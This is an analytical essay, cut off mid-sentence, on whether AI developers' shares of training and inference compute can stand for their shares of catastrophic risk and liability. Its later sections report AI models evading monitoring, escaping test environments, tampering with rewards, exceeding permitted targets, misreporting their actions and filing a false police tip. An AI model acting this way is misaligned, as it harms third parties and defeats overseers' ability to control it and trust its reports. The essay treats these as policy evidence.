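*Beyond Training*, a September 2026 review of how training-compute rules treat inference, finds that the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice attach no duties to it. California's SB 53 doesn't count inference either.

The review lists four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, expanding a model, and using unusually heavy inference. Only the last needs no additional training compute. At Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, could perform like one trained with 9 × 10²⁵ if users ran it with 14 times as many tokens. The Act's rules on systemic risk would apply to the smaller model only if the Commission designated it.

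Once the EU's AI Act covers a model, inference compute does matter. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, recognises that risk assessments should take account of the compute available at inference. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises a more specific commitment, under which signatories must test models in ways that match what potential attackers could do, for example by adapting test-time compute. Given AISI's results, a hacking test that stops at 2.5 million tokens probably doesn't meet this commitment when the likely attacker is well funded.

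Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining alongside the usual 10²⁶, for models whose post-training prepares them for heavy inference. He concedes that this would blur the clear line that makes thresholds useful.

### Leaving it out, adding it or reporting it separately

The best reason to leave inference out of a compute share is that training compute still limits what inference can achieve. If better-trained models do better at every inference budget, a ranking by training compute will often hold whatever users do later. Training compute is also fixed once training ends, while inference compute grows for as long as anyone uses the model. The best reason to include inference is how much it improves performance. Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that extra inference accounts for most of the recent improvement in AI.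 Even if that is too strong, a measure that doesn't distinguish a 2-hour time horizon from a 14-hour one misses a large difference in capability.

Adding inference compute to the total would stop a developer from lowering its share by training less and running its models for longer. The total would also reflect how many copies of a model are running, which matters because, as Epoch AI notes, running twice as many copies doubles the model's output.

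But simply adding inference compute to training compute would mostly measure how many customers a company has. Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year at the speed Meta achieved in training. If 40 percent of the fleet served customers at a tenth of that speed, inference would use 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, six times as much as a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of that would go to ordinary work such as emails and routine code, and the few dangerous tasks would barely affect the total.

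Reporting inference compute as a second figure keeps it separate from training compute. This is practical because the logs Dean and Larsen propose would already supply the figure. The main objection is that anyone who has to divide up a bill needs a single share, and so must still choose how to weight the two figures. An inference total also would not have distinguished A from B in the example above.

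I think a second figure is still the best choice, as long as the developer also publishes the largest budget it allows for a single task and test results at several budgets up to that limit. The total gives a rough idea of how many copies are running, and the test results show what one copy can do.

### Whose inference it is

A developer decides how much compute to use for training a model, but someone else often decides how much to use for running it. A customer may pay for a hundred attempts at the same problem. A cloud company may serve the model to its own clients, and people who download a model can run it on their own chips without telling anyone. Companies and people outside the leading labs have plenty of computing capacity for running models.

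Counting all the compute used to run a developer's models would hold it responsible for other people's choices, but counting only inference on chips it rents or owns creates a bad incentive. Suppose developers A and B each train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. A's customers use 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of inference and B's use 10²⁶, all on the developers' chips. Adding inference raises A's share from 50 to 67 percent. If A then lets everyone download its model and its customers move to their own chips, its share falls to 33 percent. A's measured contribution to risk has halved, even though it can no longer monitor or cut off users.

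A fairer rule would count inference compute toward whoever can limit it. A developer's internal use, including the agents that do its research, fairly clearly belongs in the developer's total. When a developer sells access, it has much of the control because it sets the price and the maximum budget per task and can refuse customers, but the customer chooses the task. When a cloud company serves the model under its own terms, much of the developer's control passes to the cloud company. *Beyond Training* treats developers, deployers and users as separate roles for a similar reason, since each can evade different safeguards.

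This rule doesn't fit downloadable models well. The developer can't limit how people use a model after release, so the rule assigns it none of the compute used to run the model, even though the developer chose to release it. Nobody has a record of that inference either. A regulator could instead test the model with an inference budget that a well-funded attacker could afford, and hold the developer responsible for the result from the day of release.

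## Checking whether more compute means more danger

The corrections for algorithms, RL and inference are all attempts to estimate capability from operations. Even if they worked perfectly, compute share would measure risk only if more capable models were more dangerous by a predictable amount.

### Hooker's critique and the replies

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that compute thresholds are likely to fail because nobody can reliably predict which abilities emerge at which scale. Cohere, the AI company whose research lab Hooker led, summarizes the evidence in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). Some of it concerns capability. For example, Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. But developers often train small models on much more text, so the difference in training compute is smaller than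 the difference in parameters.

Most of Cohere's evidence about danger concerns factors that a FLOP count leaves out. A model of any size can pick up harmful material from its training data. The same model can do more damage summarising hospital notes than searching a historical archive, and safety training can make two equally capable models behave differently. Cohere compares measuring risk in FLOP to judging electrical danger by wattage, regardless of whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire.

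Many of Cohere's examples are everyday harms, such as bias and toxic language, which a small model can cause. A catastrophe may require abilities that only the strongest models have, so the critique is weaker for catastrophic risk.

Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of this. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) accepts that compute can be a poor proxy, but argues that it may be the only tenable one until governments can evaluate AI systems well themselves. If crossing a threshold only means registering a model, a mistake does little harm. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that dangerous-capability tests miss failures nobody thought to test for. It proposes using the tests to adjust the compute threshold over time. Both arguments support using compute as a filter, which requires a much weaker link between compute and danger than using a developer's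 share of compute to measure its contribution to risk.

### Putting the relationship into a formula

A simple way to describe how danger might depend on compute is

risk ∝ C^a

where C is a developer's compute and a is an exponent that someone has to estimate. (It is unrelated to the private efficiency a(i) used earlier.) Quadrupling compute doubles the risk if a is 0.5, quadruples it if a is 1, and multiplies it by 16 if a is 2. Compute share equals risk share only when a is 1.

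The exponent a also determines whether the number of developers affects total risk. Suppose one company's compute is divided equally between two companies, and nothing else changes. Total risk rises by 41 percent if a is 0.5, stays the same if a is 1, and halves if a is 2.

The formula has some theoretical basis. In the model that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. If each extra point of capability multiplies danger by the same factor, danger follows a power law in effective compute, like the formula above. Their scores imply that GPT-5 had about ten times as much effective compute as Claude Opus 4. It would be about 3 times as dangerous if a is 0.5, 10 times if a is 1, and 100 times if a is 2. A hundredfold difference between two leading models of mid-2025 seems too large, but no one has measured the difference in danger.

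Danger might instead begin only above some level of compute, C₀, and grow in proportion to the excess. Suppose C₀ is 10²⁶ FLOP:

| Developer's largest run | Share of compute | Share of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 22% | 0% |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 29% | 17% |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 49% | 83% |

Better algorithms would keep lowering C₀. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, C₀ falls to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year, and a new model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be well above it.

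### Whether the largest efforts become dangerous first

The best argument for some link between compute and danger is that new dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the leading developers' most ambitious models. OpenAI rates its models using the levels of dangerous capability set out in its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

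Eleven weeks later, OpenAI released two models together. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the frontier model and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but only Astra reached High in AI self-improvement.

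This pattern fits the claim that dangers start at the frontier, but it also shows that they may not stay there long. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had published the models' training compute. Sol may have been expensive to train even if it is cheap to run, and it may have been distilled from a larger model.

Being the first to release a model with a given dangerous capability may matter in itself. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI gave its downloadable model gpt-oss-120b extra training to see how dangerous someone could make it in biology. The retrained model added minimal risk beyond that of existing downloadable models. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* judges the misuse risk of Evo 2, an open biology model, to be low because other public models already outperform it.

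If a developer adds little danger by catching up with the leader, the leader's share of the added risk is larger than its share of compute. But a new model has to be compared with models that an attacker could already get, because a downloadable model can add danger even when a rival has an equally capable one under close guard.

### Specialised biology models

Biological AI models are the clearest exception to a simple relationship between compute and danger. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* says that compute strongly predicts chatbots' capabilities, and therefore their risks, but treats whether this holds for specialised biological tools as an open question. The forum post *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* describes the benefits of scale in these models as modest or inconsistent, and reports that experts suspect the models are limited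 more by a lack of data than by a lack of compute.

Epoch AI has collected data on more than 360 biology models, including new estimates of their training compute. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, find that this compute grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and then more slowly. GovAI estimates that the compute of leading biology models is now growing 2 to 4× a year, compared with about 5× for frontier language models. The combined compute share of biology developers is therefore probably shrinking, whether or not their models are becoming more dangerous.

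Proponents of regulating AI through compute have long recognised that dangerous specialised models can need little of it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists such models among the limits of the approach. The revoked US executive order had a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. Cohere points out that a developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping the amount of biological data small.

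Suppose one developer trains a biology model with 10²⁴ FLOP and another trains a language model with 10²⁶. The biology developer used 1 percent of their combined compute. If the order's two thresholds marked equally worrying models, and danger grew in proportion to compute for each type, each operation used to train the biology model would count as much as a thousand used to train the language model. The biology developer's share would then be 91 percent. The order's drafters probably didn't intend the thresholds to be used for this conversion, but nobody has published a better conversion rate.

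Some of the danger may also come from combining frontier systems with specialised tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that frontier systems could weaken the safeguards on these tools, for example by approximating functions that a tool's maker had restricted. Neither developer's compute would then be a good measure of the combination's danger. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) bases its biological risk tiers on capability, accessibility and possible consequences together, so the same capability can belong to different tiers in different settings.

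### Trends in autonomy and hacking

The evidence that compute predicts dangerous ability is better for autonomy. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* notes that compute and METR's time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. It combines this with a model in which investment in compute also improves algorithms, and derives that growth in time horizon is proportional to growth in compute. Using OpenAI's own projection of its compute, it forecasts that models that can complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time will arrive seven years later than extrapolating the trend would suggest.

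This describes progress over several years and doesn't directly compare developers at one moment. If compute improves algorithms that everyone then copies, a small developer's models can improve because a large developer bought more chips.

The trend in hacking ability also shows how much an estimate of a depends on the method. Suppose danger is proportional to AISI's time horizons for cybersecurity tasks, which doubled about every 79 days at the lower token limit and every 45 days at the higher one. Dividing their growth rate by the growth rate of compute gives a:

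| Measure of compute | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, growing 5× a year | a = 2.0 | a = 3.5 |
| Effective compute, growing 30× a year | a = 0.9 | a = 1.7 |

The values in the first row are almost certainly too high for comparing developers, because they include improvements that came from better algorithms rather than more compute. The second row avoids this problem, but the 30× figure is very uncertain. Both rows also depend on a doubtful assumption, since there is no evidence that a model that can complete a 14-hour task is seven times as dangerous as one limited to 2-hour tasks.

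### From ability to expected harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to go from ability to harm. For each type of attack, they calculate

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the damage from each success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between this figure with AI and without it. If an attack has several stages and all must succeed, P is the product of the probabilities of each stage, given success in the earlier ones.

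Multiplying the stages has a large effect on the exponent. Take a 32-step attack, the length of the simulated one AISI used, and suppose that every tenfold increase in compute halves a model's chance of failing at each step. If nothing but P changes, the exponent falls steadily:

| Compute | Success at each step | Success at all 32 | a since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 80% | 0.08% | – |
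| 10 units | 90% | 3.4% | 1.6 |
| 100 units | 95% | 19% | 0.8 |
| 1,000 units | 97.5% | 44% | 0.4 |

The halving rule is invented, but a similar pattern should hold for any long attack. A small improvement in reliability helps a model that almost always fails much more than one that usually succeeds. So a may be well above 1 when an ability first appears and well below 1 a few years later. It would also differ between kinds of attack at any one time.

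Anterola and colleagues chose the input values for their cyber calculation themselves, as an illustration, so their results can't establish the value of *a*. When they applied the same method to biology, they found too little evidence to support any number.

### What operations can't show

The formula also needs a factor for everything else that affects danger:

risk = m × C^a

Here m covers alignment (whether a model reliably does what its developer intends), safeguards against misuse, security against theft, and who can use the model. There is good evidence that m differs between developers. If it were the same for all of them, it would cancel out of their shares, as algorithmic progress common to all developers does.

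The closest thing to a controlled test of alignment is an experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic gave an Opus-class model further training on 80 real RL environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its isolated test environment, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Anthropic doesn't give the compute used for the extra training, but the flaws in the environments clearly affected the model's behavior, and measuring compute would not reveal that effect. The experiment does not show how often such a model would cause real harm.

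The same document describes changes that make m smaller but barely affect training compute, or even add to it. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of RL on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to fool its training process. The discarded training still counts towards the company's R&D compute. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month, and found problems in over 10 percent of the environments in use.

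Anthropic also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights (a model's trained parameters). A thief who copies the weights gets a trained model without using any training compute. Anthropic thinks Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, so good security probably matters more as models become more capable.

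How people access a model can also change its danger. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a factor that equals 1 for a public service, less than 1 for restricted access and possibly more than 1 for downloadable weights. Suppose two developers have identical models, and restricting access halves the expected harm while releasing the weights doubles it. The developer that restricts access then accounts for 20 percent of their combined risk, and the one that releases the weights accounts for 80 percent.

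Safety research can raise a developer's share of R&D compute while lowering its share of the risk. Suppose two developers each use 100 units of R&D compute, and one then adds 20 units of safety research. Its compute share rises from 50 to 55 percent. If the research halves the danger of its models, its share of the risk falls to 33 percent. A measure that always counts safety research as added danger is therefore hard to defend, although the halving is an assumption, and safety research can also increase capability or lead a company to release a model it would otherwise hold back.

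### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's 2026 models show that alignment can get better or worse from one release to the next. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted targets. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did.

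On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model scored below its predecessor on two tests, which covered staying within its authorised scope and reporting its own actions. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, also said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Persistence makes a model more useful, but it can also lead the model to exceed limits it should stay within.

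Shelving the model greatly reduced the number of people who could misuse it, but didn't change the compute OpenAI had used to train it. Another developer might have released a model with the same scores, and its compute share would have been no higher. Some risk remains if OpenAI keeps the weights, because staff could use the shelved model internally or someone could steal it. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

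The case doesn't show that danger is unrelated to compute. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the later model used slightly more or several times as much. Test scores are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. Anthropic said it didn't report full results from one set of alignment tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often recognised that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025).

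### The false tip from Claude Haiku 4.5

On 18 July 2026, outside any such test, Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder, offering to describe someone it had supposedly seen near the scene. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model was inventing example tasks and performing them on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit filling in forms. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) places the model in the company's small, fast class.

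The police system flagged the tip as spam, and no homicide investigator received it. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having minimal real-world impact and being much less severe than the security incidents the company had reported earlier in the year.

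This one incident is enough to show that the largest models aren't the only ones that take harmful actions their developers didn't intend. But a false tip is very far from a catastrophe, and the gap in the instructions may have mattered more than the model's size.

The more serious incidents involved stronger models. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes four cases from Anthropic's review, or about one per 120 million transcripts. The models included Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and an unreleased research model. These cases are limited evidence that danger rises with capability, because all four came from evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One also can't compare the models' incident rates without knowing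 how many transcripts came from each under similar conditions.

Even a fair comparison would reveal little with so few cases. Suppose developer A has ten times B's compute, their models are used equally often, and each developer has had one serious incident. The standard 95 percent interval for the ratio of their true incident rates is 1/78 to 78. In the formula, a could then be anywhere from −1.9 to 1.9, so the data wouldn't even show whether more compute increases or reduces the risk.

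### Why no data fix the exponent

We cannot estimate *a* from existing data. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, and there have been no AI catastrophes from which to calculate rates. Estimating *a* from smaller harms is not much easier. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime would cost about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI added $20 billion a year, the increase would be too small to detect given that uncertainty, and investigators would still have to work out which developer's model each attacker had used.

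Developers' own risk ratings can't show how danger changes with compute either. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes the harm it would add. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold. Ratings also only rank models, so they don't show whether a Critical model is twice or a hundred times as dangerous as a High one. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) concludes that the company's models of summer 2025 posed no significant risk of autonomously contributing to later catastrophes, but a verbal conclusion can't be used to fit a curve of danger against compute.

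Even without data, we can see that the formula has a limit, because a probability can't exceed 100 percent. Suppose a developer's models have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe this year, its effective compute grows 30× a year, and m stays the same. If a is 0.5, the chance rises to about 5 percent next year and 30 percent the year after. If a is 1, it rises to 30 percent next year, and the formula gives 900 percent the year after. If a is 2, the formula gives 900 percent next year. To keep the probability below 100 percent, either a has to fall as danger grows or safeguards have to reduce m very quickly.

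Several developers could provide better evidence by telling an auditor how much compute they used to train each model and letting the auditor run the same dangerous-capability tests on all their models. Each model would get the same token budget and be tested with safeguards on and off. The results would show how ability rises with compute and how much the safeguards help. Someone would still have to judge how much more harm a given increase in ability would cause. Until such tests are done, anyone who uses the formula has to choose the value of *a* by judgement, and 0.5, 1 and 2 are all defensible.

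## Deciding whether a share of compute can be a share of responsibility

Even if we knew exactly how danger rises with compute, we would still have to divide responsibility for a single catastrophe, or for the chance of one, among several developers. Climate negotiators and American courts have faced a similar problem, and tried to divide responsibility for harm in proportion to something countable. The negotiators used greenhouse gas emissions, and the courts used sales of a drug.

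### Shares of past emissions

In May 1997, while governments were negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, Brazil proposed that industrialised countries divide the burden of cutting emissions according to how much warming each was responsible for. The secretariat of the UN climate convention published the text in *Implementation of the Berlin Mandate* (UNFCCC, 1997). An agreed climate model would convert each country's emissions into a rise in average global temperature, and each country's share of the combined rise would be its share of responsibility.

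Brazil chose temperature because annual emissions gave a very different result. In the scenario it used, developing countries' annual emissions would equal those of industrialised countries by 2037, but their contribution to warming would not match that of industrialised countries until 2162.

Governments at Kyoto sent the method for further study instead of adopting it, as edie's *Climate proposal overestimates industrialised countries contribution to CO2 increases* reports. Later research found that the shares were fairly stable. *Comparison of formalisms for attributing responsibility for climate change* (Trudinger and Enting, 2005) found that switching between attribution methods typically changed the results by no more than a few percent. Other choices, such as the climate model and the gases included, mattered about five times as much. *Calculating historical contributions to climate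 change* compares five indicators and finds that on all of them industrialised countries had contributed about 60 percent and developing countries about 40 percent, though results for individual countries may differ more.

Researchers then applied the idea to companies. *Tracing anthropogenic carbon dioxide and methane emissions* (Heede, 2013) attributes 63 percent of all industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions to 90 producers of fossil fuels and cement, using production records going back to 1854. Chevron came first with 3.52 percent of the world total, and Saudi Aramco was third with 3.17 percent. In 2010 alone, however, Saudi Aramco's emissions were nearly four times Chevron's.

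Heede wanted to lay possible groundwork for apportioning responsibility, and assigned each tonne of emissions to the company that extracted the fuel. One could also assign it to the power station that burned the fuel or the country that used the electricity. Compute presents the same choice, since a chipmaker, a cloud company, a developer and a customer can all have a part in the same operations.

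Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimated the income lost to heat because of individual companies' emissions. They simulated the actual climate with a simple climate model, then simulated it again without one company's emissions. They converted the temperature difference into changes in the five hottest days of each year, and those changes into lost income. By this "leave-one-out" method, Chevron's emissions caused about $2 trillion in heat-related losses between 1991 and 2020, with a 90 percent range of $0.8 to $3.6 trillion.

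Their results show whether the harms from individual emitters add up to the harm from all of them together. Removing the five largest emitters one at a time gives losses that total $9.4 trillion, and removing all five at once gives about $9 trillion, the same to the nearest trillion. Each additional percentage point of the world's emissions since 1850 adds roughly $834 billion in losses.

Losses don't track emissions perfectly, because timing matters too. Saudi Aramco emitted 17 percent more carbon dioxide than Chevron between 1920 and 2020, but the estimated losses it caused are only about 4 percent higher, probably because more of its emissions came late in the period. The start date of the count matters more. A company responsible for 5 percent of emissions caused $4.2 trillion in losses if the count starts in 1850, but $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990, around when scientists reached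 a consensus on climate change.

Damage from a single event is harder to divide among emitters than damage from thirty years of accumulated heat. Callahan and Mankin estimate that Chevron's emissions cost Russia $2.8 billion in the 2010 heatwave, but the 90 percent range runs from a gain of $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion. Courts have been slow to accept either kind of estimate. As of May 2025, only a small fraction of climate lawsuits had succeeded, and none of those had led to liability damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025).

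### Market shares of an identical drug

The best-known legal precedent for dividing liability in proportion to an input is the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). The case concerned DES, a synthetic oestrogen that doctors gave pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. The drug could cause cancer in their daughters, which took at least ten or twelve years to appear. About 200 companies had made it from the same formula, and by the time Judith Sindell sued, nobody could tell which company had made the pills her mother took.

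Courts normally require a plaintiff to show that a particular defendant caused the injury. The Supreme Court of California ruled that Sindell could instead sue companies that together had made a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company would pay the same share of the damages as it had of the market, unless it showed that it couldn't have made the pills her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it didn't start making DES until after Sindell was born.

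This logic requires many victims. If a company sold 30 percent of the pills and the drug injured 1,000 women, its pills probably injured about 300 of them. Paying 30 percent of the damages in all 1,000 cases costs the company about as much as paying in full for those 300 injuries. The court itself said that each company's liability would roughly match the harm from its own products.

In any one case, the result is much less accurate. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company could have to pay for an injury it very probably did not cause. A company with 10 percent of the market has a 90 percent chance of being innocent in each case. The majority's answer works only if the errors average out over many cases, and a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt an AI company may happen only once.

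### Whether operations are like tonnes or pills

Emissions and DES pills support proportional shares for different reasons. Carbon dioxide from Chevron and Gazprom mixes in the same atmosphere, and the warming depends on the total. With DES, a single company's pills injured a given woman. Because every pill was about equally dangerous, a company's market share measured the chance that its pills were the ones that injured her.

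A developer's share of compute could mean its part in a harm that all the developers cause together, or the chance that a catastrophe, if one occurs, comes from its models.

The first meaning requires compute to add up across companies, and mostly it doesn't. If two developers each train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, nobody can combine the two into a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶. Developers do learn from one another's published research and sometimes train on the outputs of one another's models, and agents from several companies could overload the same defences at once. But these links are much weaker than the mixing of gases in the atmosphere.

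The second meaning requires operations to be about equally dangerous whoever performs them. The arithmetic is interchangeable, but the same number of operations can produce very different risks depending on a developer's algorithms, safeguards and security. A closer comparison would be a drug that 200 companies made from 200 secret recipes. Market share would be a poor guide to which companies caused the injuries, even with thousands of victims.

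Investigators may also be able to tell whose model caused a catastrophe, for example from server logs. The reasoning behind the DES ruling would then not support dividing the damages, because a maker that could show its pills weren't involved paid nothing. Friedman's proposal could still make the other frontier companies pay part of the damages. This is closer to mutual insurance, and it needs a different justification, such as the incentive it gives companies to watch one another.

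An older case, *Hall v. Du Pont* (1972), offers some support for that kind of arrangement. Children hurt by blasting caps sued six manufacturers that made up almost the entire American industry. The six had followed common safety practices and delegated some safety work to their trade association, so the judge reasoned that they could be said to control the risk jointly and was willing to shift the burden of proof to all of them. The judge also warned that a rule fair for five or ten producers might be unfair for a great many small ones. The Supreme Court of California declined to apply this theory to DES, partly because the drug had so many makers.

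Frontier AI has about five leading developers, which is few enough for the blasting-cap theory, but it is less clear that they jointly control the risk. Joint control would be a reason to hold all of them responsible, but no particular reason to divide the damages by compute.

Both precedents also leave open whether anyone did something wrong. The Supreme Court of California was choosing between an innocent plaintiff and companies that she said had failed to test the drug or warn of its dangers. A large compute share isn't evidence of negligence, since a developer with any share may have taken every reasonable precaution or none.

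### Parfit's objection to dividing the total

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, rejects the "share-of-the-total" view, which assesses what people do by giving each of them a fraction of a joint result. He argues that we should ask what difference each act makes compared with the alternatives.

Philosophy Now retells one of Derek Parfit's examples. A hundred people will die unless you and three other rescuers all help to save them. Nobody else can take your place, but you could go elsewhere and save fifty people by yourself. If each rescuer gets credit for a quarter of the hundred, you should leave, because fifty is more than twenty-five. But if you leave, all hundred die, so your joining makes a difference of a hundred lives even though your share is only twenty-five.

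Dividing the total can also give you too much credit. If enough people would help without you, joining them saves nobody, but you would still get credit for some of the lives saved.

A developer's share of compute can overstate or understate the risk it adds. Suppose a new company is deciding whether to build frontier models, and expects to have 20 percent of the industry's compute if it does. If the total risk would then be 10 percent, dividing the risk by compute would assign it 2 percentage points. But its entry might add nothing, because its rivals would have built equally dangerous models anyway. Or it might start a race that raises the total from 5 percent to 10, in which case its entry adds 5 points.

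Suppose two developers independently release models that are each enough to cause the same catastrophe. Neither release makes a difference, because the other would have caused the catastrophe anyway. If we judge each act only by the difference it makes, neither developer did anything wrong, which would be a strange conclusion. Parfit avoids it by allowing that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

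*The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) describes an objection to this reply from the philosopher Ben Eggleston, who thinks the reply commits Parfit to saying that merely taking part in something can matter morally. That would be hard to reconcile with Parfit's reasons for rejecting shares. Even if the reply succeeds, it shows only that both developers acted wrongly, not how much each should pay.

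### Degrees of causation and the Shapley value

Two other philosophers, Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, defended the idea of degrees of causation in 2009, using a test from legal theory. Under this test, something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient to produce the result. When two developers could each cause the catastrophe alone, both count as causes, because each is the one necessary member of a sufficient set. A developer that is necessary in more of the sufficient sets can be said to have contributed more.

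The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, turns a similar idea into shares that always add up to the whole. Imagine that the developers enter the industry one at a time, and record how much harm each adds when it arrives. Then average over every possible order of arrival:

φ(i) = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

S is the group of developers that arrived before i, and v(S) is the harm, or chance of harm, if only the developers in S existed.

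Take developers A, B and C with 50, 30 and 20 units of compute. Suppose that a catastrophe happens if and only if the developers in the industry have at least 60 units between them. There are six possible orders:

| Order of arrival | Combined compute | Who takes it past 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50, 80, 100 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, 70, 100 | C |
| B, A, C | 30, 80, 100 | A |
| B, C, A | 30, 50, 100 | A |
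| C, A, B | 20, 70, 100 | A |
| C, B, A | 20, 50, 100 | A |

A brings the total to 60 or more in four of the six orders, so its share is 67 percent. B and C each do so in one order and get 17 percent, even though B has 50 percent more compute than C. They get equal shares because they cannot reach 60 without A, even together, and A can reach it with either one.

The shares depend heavily on what it takes to cause the catastrophe:

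| Cause of the catastrophe | A (50) | B (30) | C (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined compute of at least 60 | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Combined compute of at least 75 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Combined compute of at least 90 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Any one developer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| One developer with more than 40 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Harm proportional to combined compute | 50% | 30% | 20% |

Only the last row gives the developers' compute shares. The climate results come close to this case because heat losses rise almost in proportion to emissions, so the choice of method makes little difference there. For AI, B could be responsible for anything from none of the catastrophe to half of it.

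The case for compute shares is better if nobody knows how much combined compute it takes to cause a catastrophe. Suppose developers A, B and C have 50, 30 and 20 units of compute, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 units. A group with 50 units then has a 50 percent chance of reaching it, and a group with 80 units has an 80 percent chance. Whatever order the developers join in, A raises the chance by 50 percentage points, B by 30 and C by 20. Their Shapley values are therefore 50, 30 and 20 percent, the same as their compute shares.

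But this still assumes that the developers' compute adds up. Suppose instead that a single developer has to reach the threshold alone, and that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 50 units. All three developers have at least 20 units, so they divide the first 20 units of the range equally. A and B divide the next 10, and A alone accounts for the last 20. A's share is then 63 percent, B's is 23 and C's is 13. Separate developers' compute mostly doesn't combine, so this assumption is probably the more realistic one. That suggests a plain compute share assigns too little responsibility to the largest developer.

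The Shapley value is a good way to see what a compute share assumes, but it can't replace the missing evidence. Calculating it requires knowing how dangerous the industry would be with every possible combination of developers. With five developers there are 31 combinations, and we have observed only one.

### Why the probabilities don't simply add up

Multiplying a total risk by compute shares gives figures that add up to the total. If we start from each developer's own chance of causing a catastrophe, they generally don't. For three independent risks, the total is

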